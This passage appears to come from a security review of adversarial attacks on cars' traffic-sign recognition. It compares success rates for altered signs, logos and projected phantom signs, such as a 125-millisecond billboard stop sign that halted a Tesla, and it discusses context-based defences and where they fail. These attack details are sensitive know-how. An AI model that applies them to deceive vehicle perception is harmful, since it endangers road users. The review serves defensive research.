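DiffSign's 83.3% is much more impressive than the 78.3%, although the two figures are close. Ji and colleagues cropped the photographs before classifying them, so no detector had to find the sign, and they didn't use a car. They also printed the examples that had transferred best in digital tests. A3 or full-size prints might have done better at a distance, because the pattern was hard to capture on the small paper.

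The car's memory of earlier frames would make this attack less likely to succeed if the goal is to keep the car from ever reading the sign correctly. If the car has five independent chances to read the sign, an attack success rate of 78.3% per frame falls to 29% for the whole approach, and 51.7% falls to about 4%. The attack has no direct equivalent for logos, which the classifier mislabels even without an attack.

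None of these physical tests altered a logo and a road sign to be classified as the same target sign and then compared them on the same car. DiffSign shows that a picture most people don't read as a sign can fool a commercial system, and Morgulis and colleagues show that altered speed limit signs can too. The difference in their success rates could come from the methods, the cars or the way the researchers selected the prints.

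### When a sign is real enough but in the wrong place

A projected sign needs no perturbation, so it can be used to test how a car responds after reading a sign that doesn't belong. In *MobilBye*, a drone projected a 90 km/h sign beside a city road with a limit of 30, and the Mobileye device displayed 90. A projection lasting a tenth of a second was enough. The device only informs the driver, so the immediate effect was an incorrect speed limit on its display.

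In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds. A Tesla Model X, with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed, stopped in the middle of the road. The car's hardware is now several years old, and later software may behave differently. But at that time, the system didn't require the sign to be visible for longer, and it didn't reject a stop sign for being part of an advertisement. If the same system had classified an altered logo as a stop sign, the car would probably have stopped for it too.

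Advertisements are also practical for an attacker. *bAdvertisement* points out that an attacker who has broken into a computer network can alter an advertisement before it is printed, without visiting the road. An altered logo could reach many places this way, whereas an attacker would usually need someone to put up an altered road sign.

An earlier version of the billboard study, *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), proposes checking each detected object's context, surface and reflected light. This check scored 0.99 at telling projected objects from real ones, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The surface and light clues would be little help against a printed logo, which has an ordinary surface and reflects light like any poster. Context could help if the logo hangs on a shopfront or a billboard, but it would help much less if the attacker mounts the logo on a pole beside the road, as in the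 2018 test, or puts an altered road sign there.

Driving models that combine vision and language might check context more broadly, because they can relate a picture to a description of the scene. A model that recognises a disc as a coffee shop's logo could reject a "stop" reading on that basis, but it would have no such basis for rejecting its reading of an altered speed limit sign. In principle, this should hinder the Logo attack more than attacks that alter real signs. That is conjecture, and one of Ma and colleagues' results suggests some caution. They tested ContraNet, a defence that checks for a mismatch between what a picture means and the features a classifier relies on. It caught the DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, even though people might not be able to read it. Logos might escape detection in the same way, because many contain lettering.
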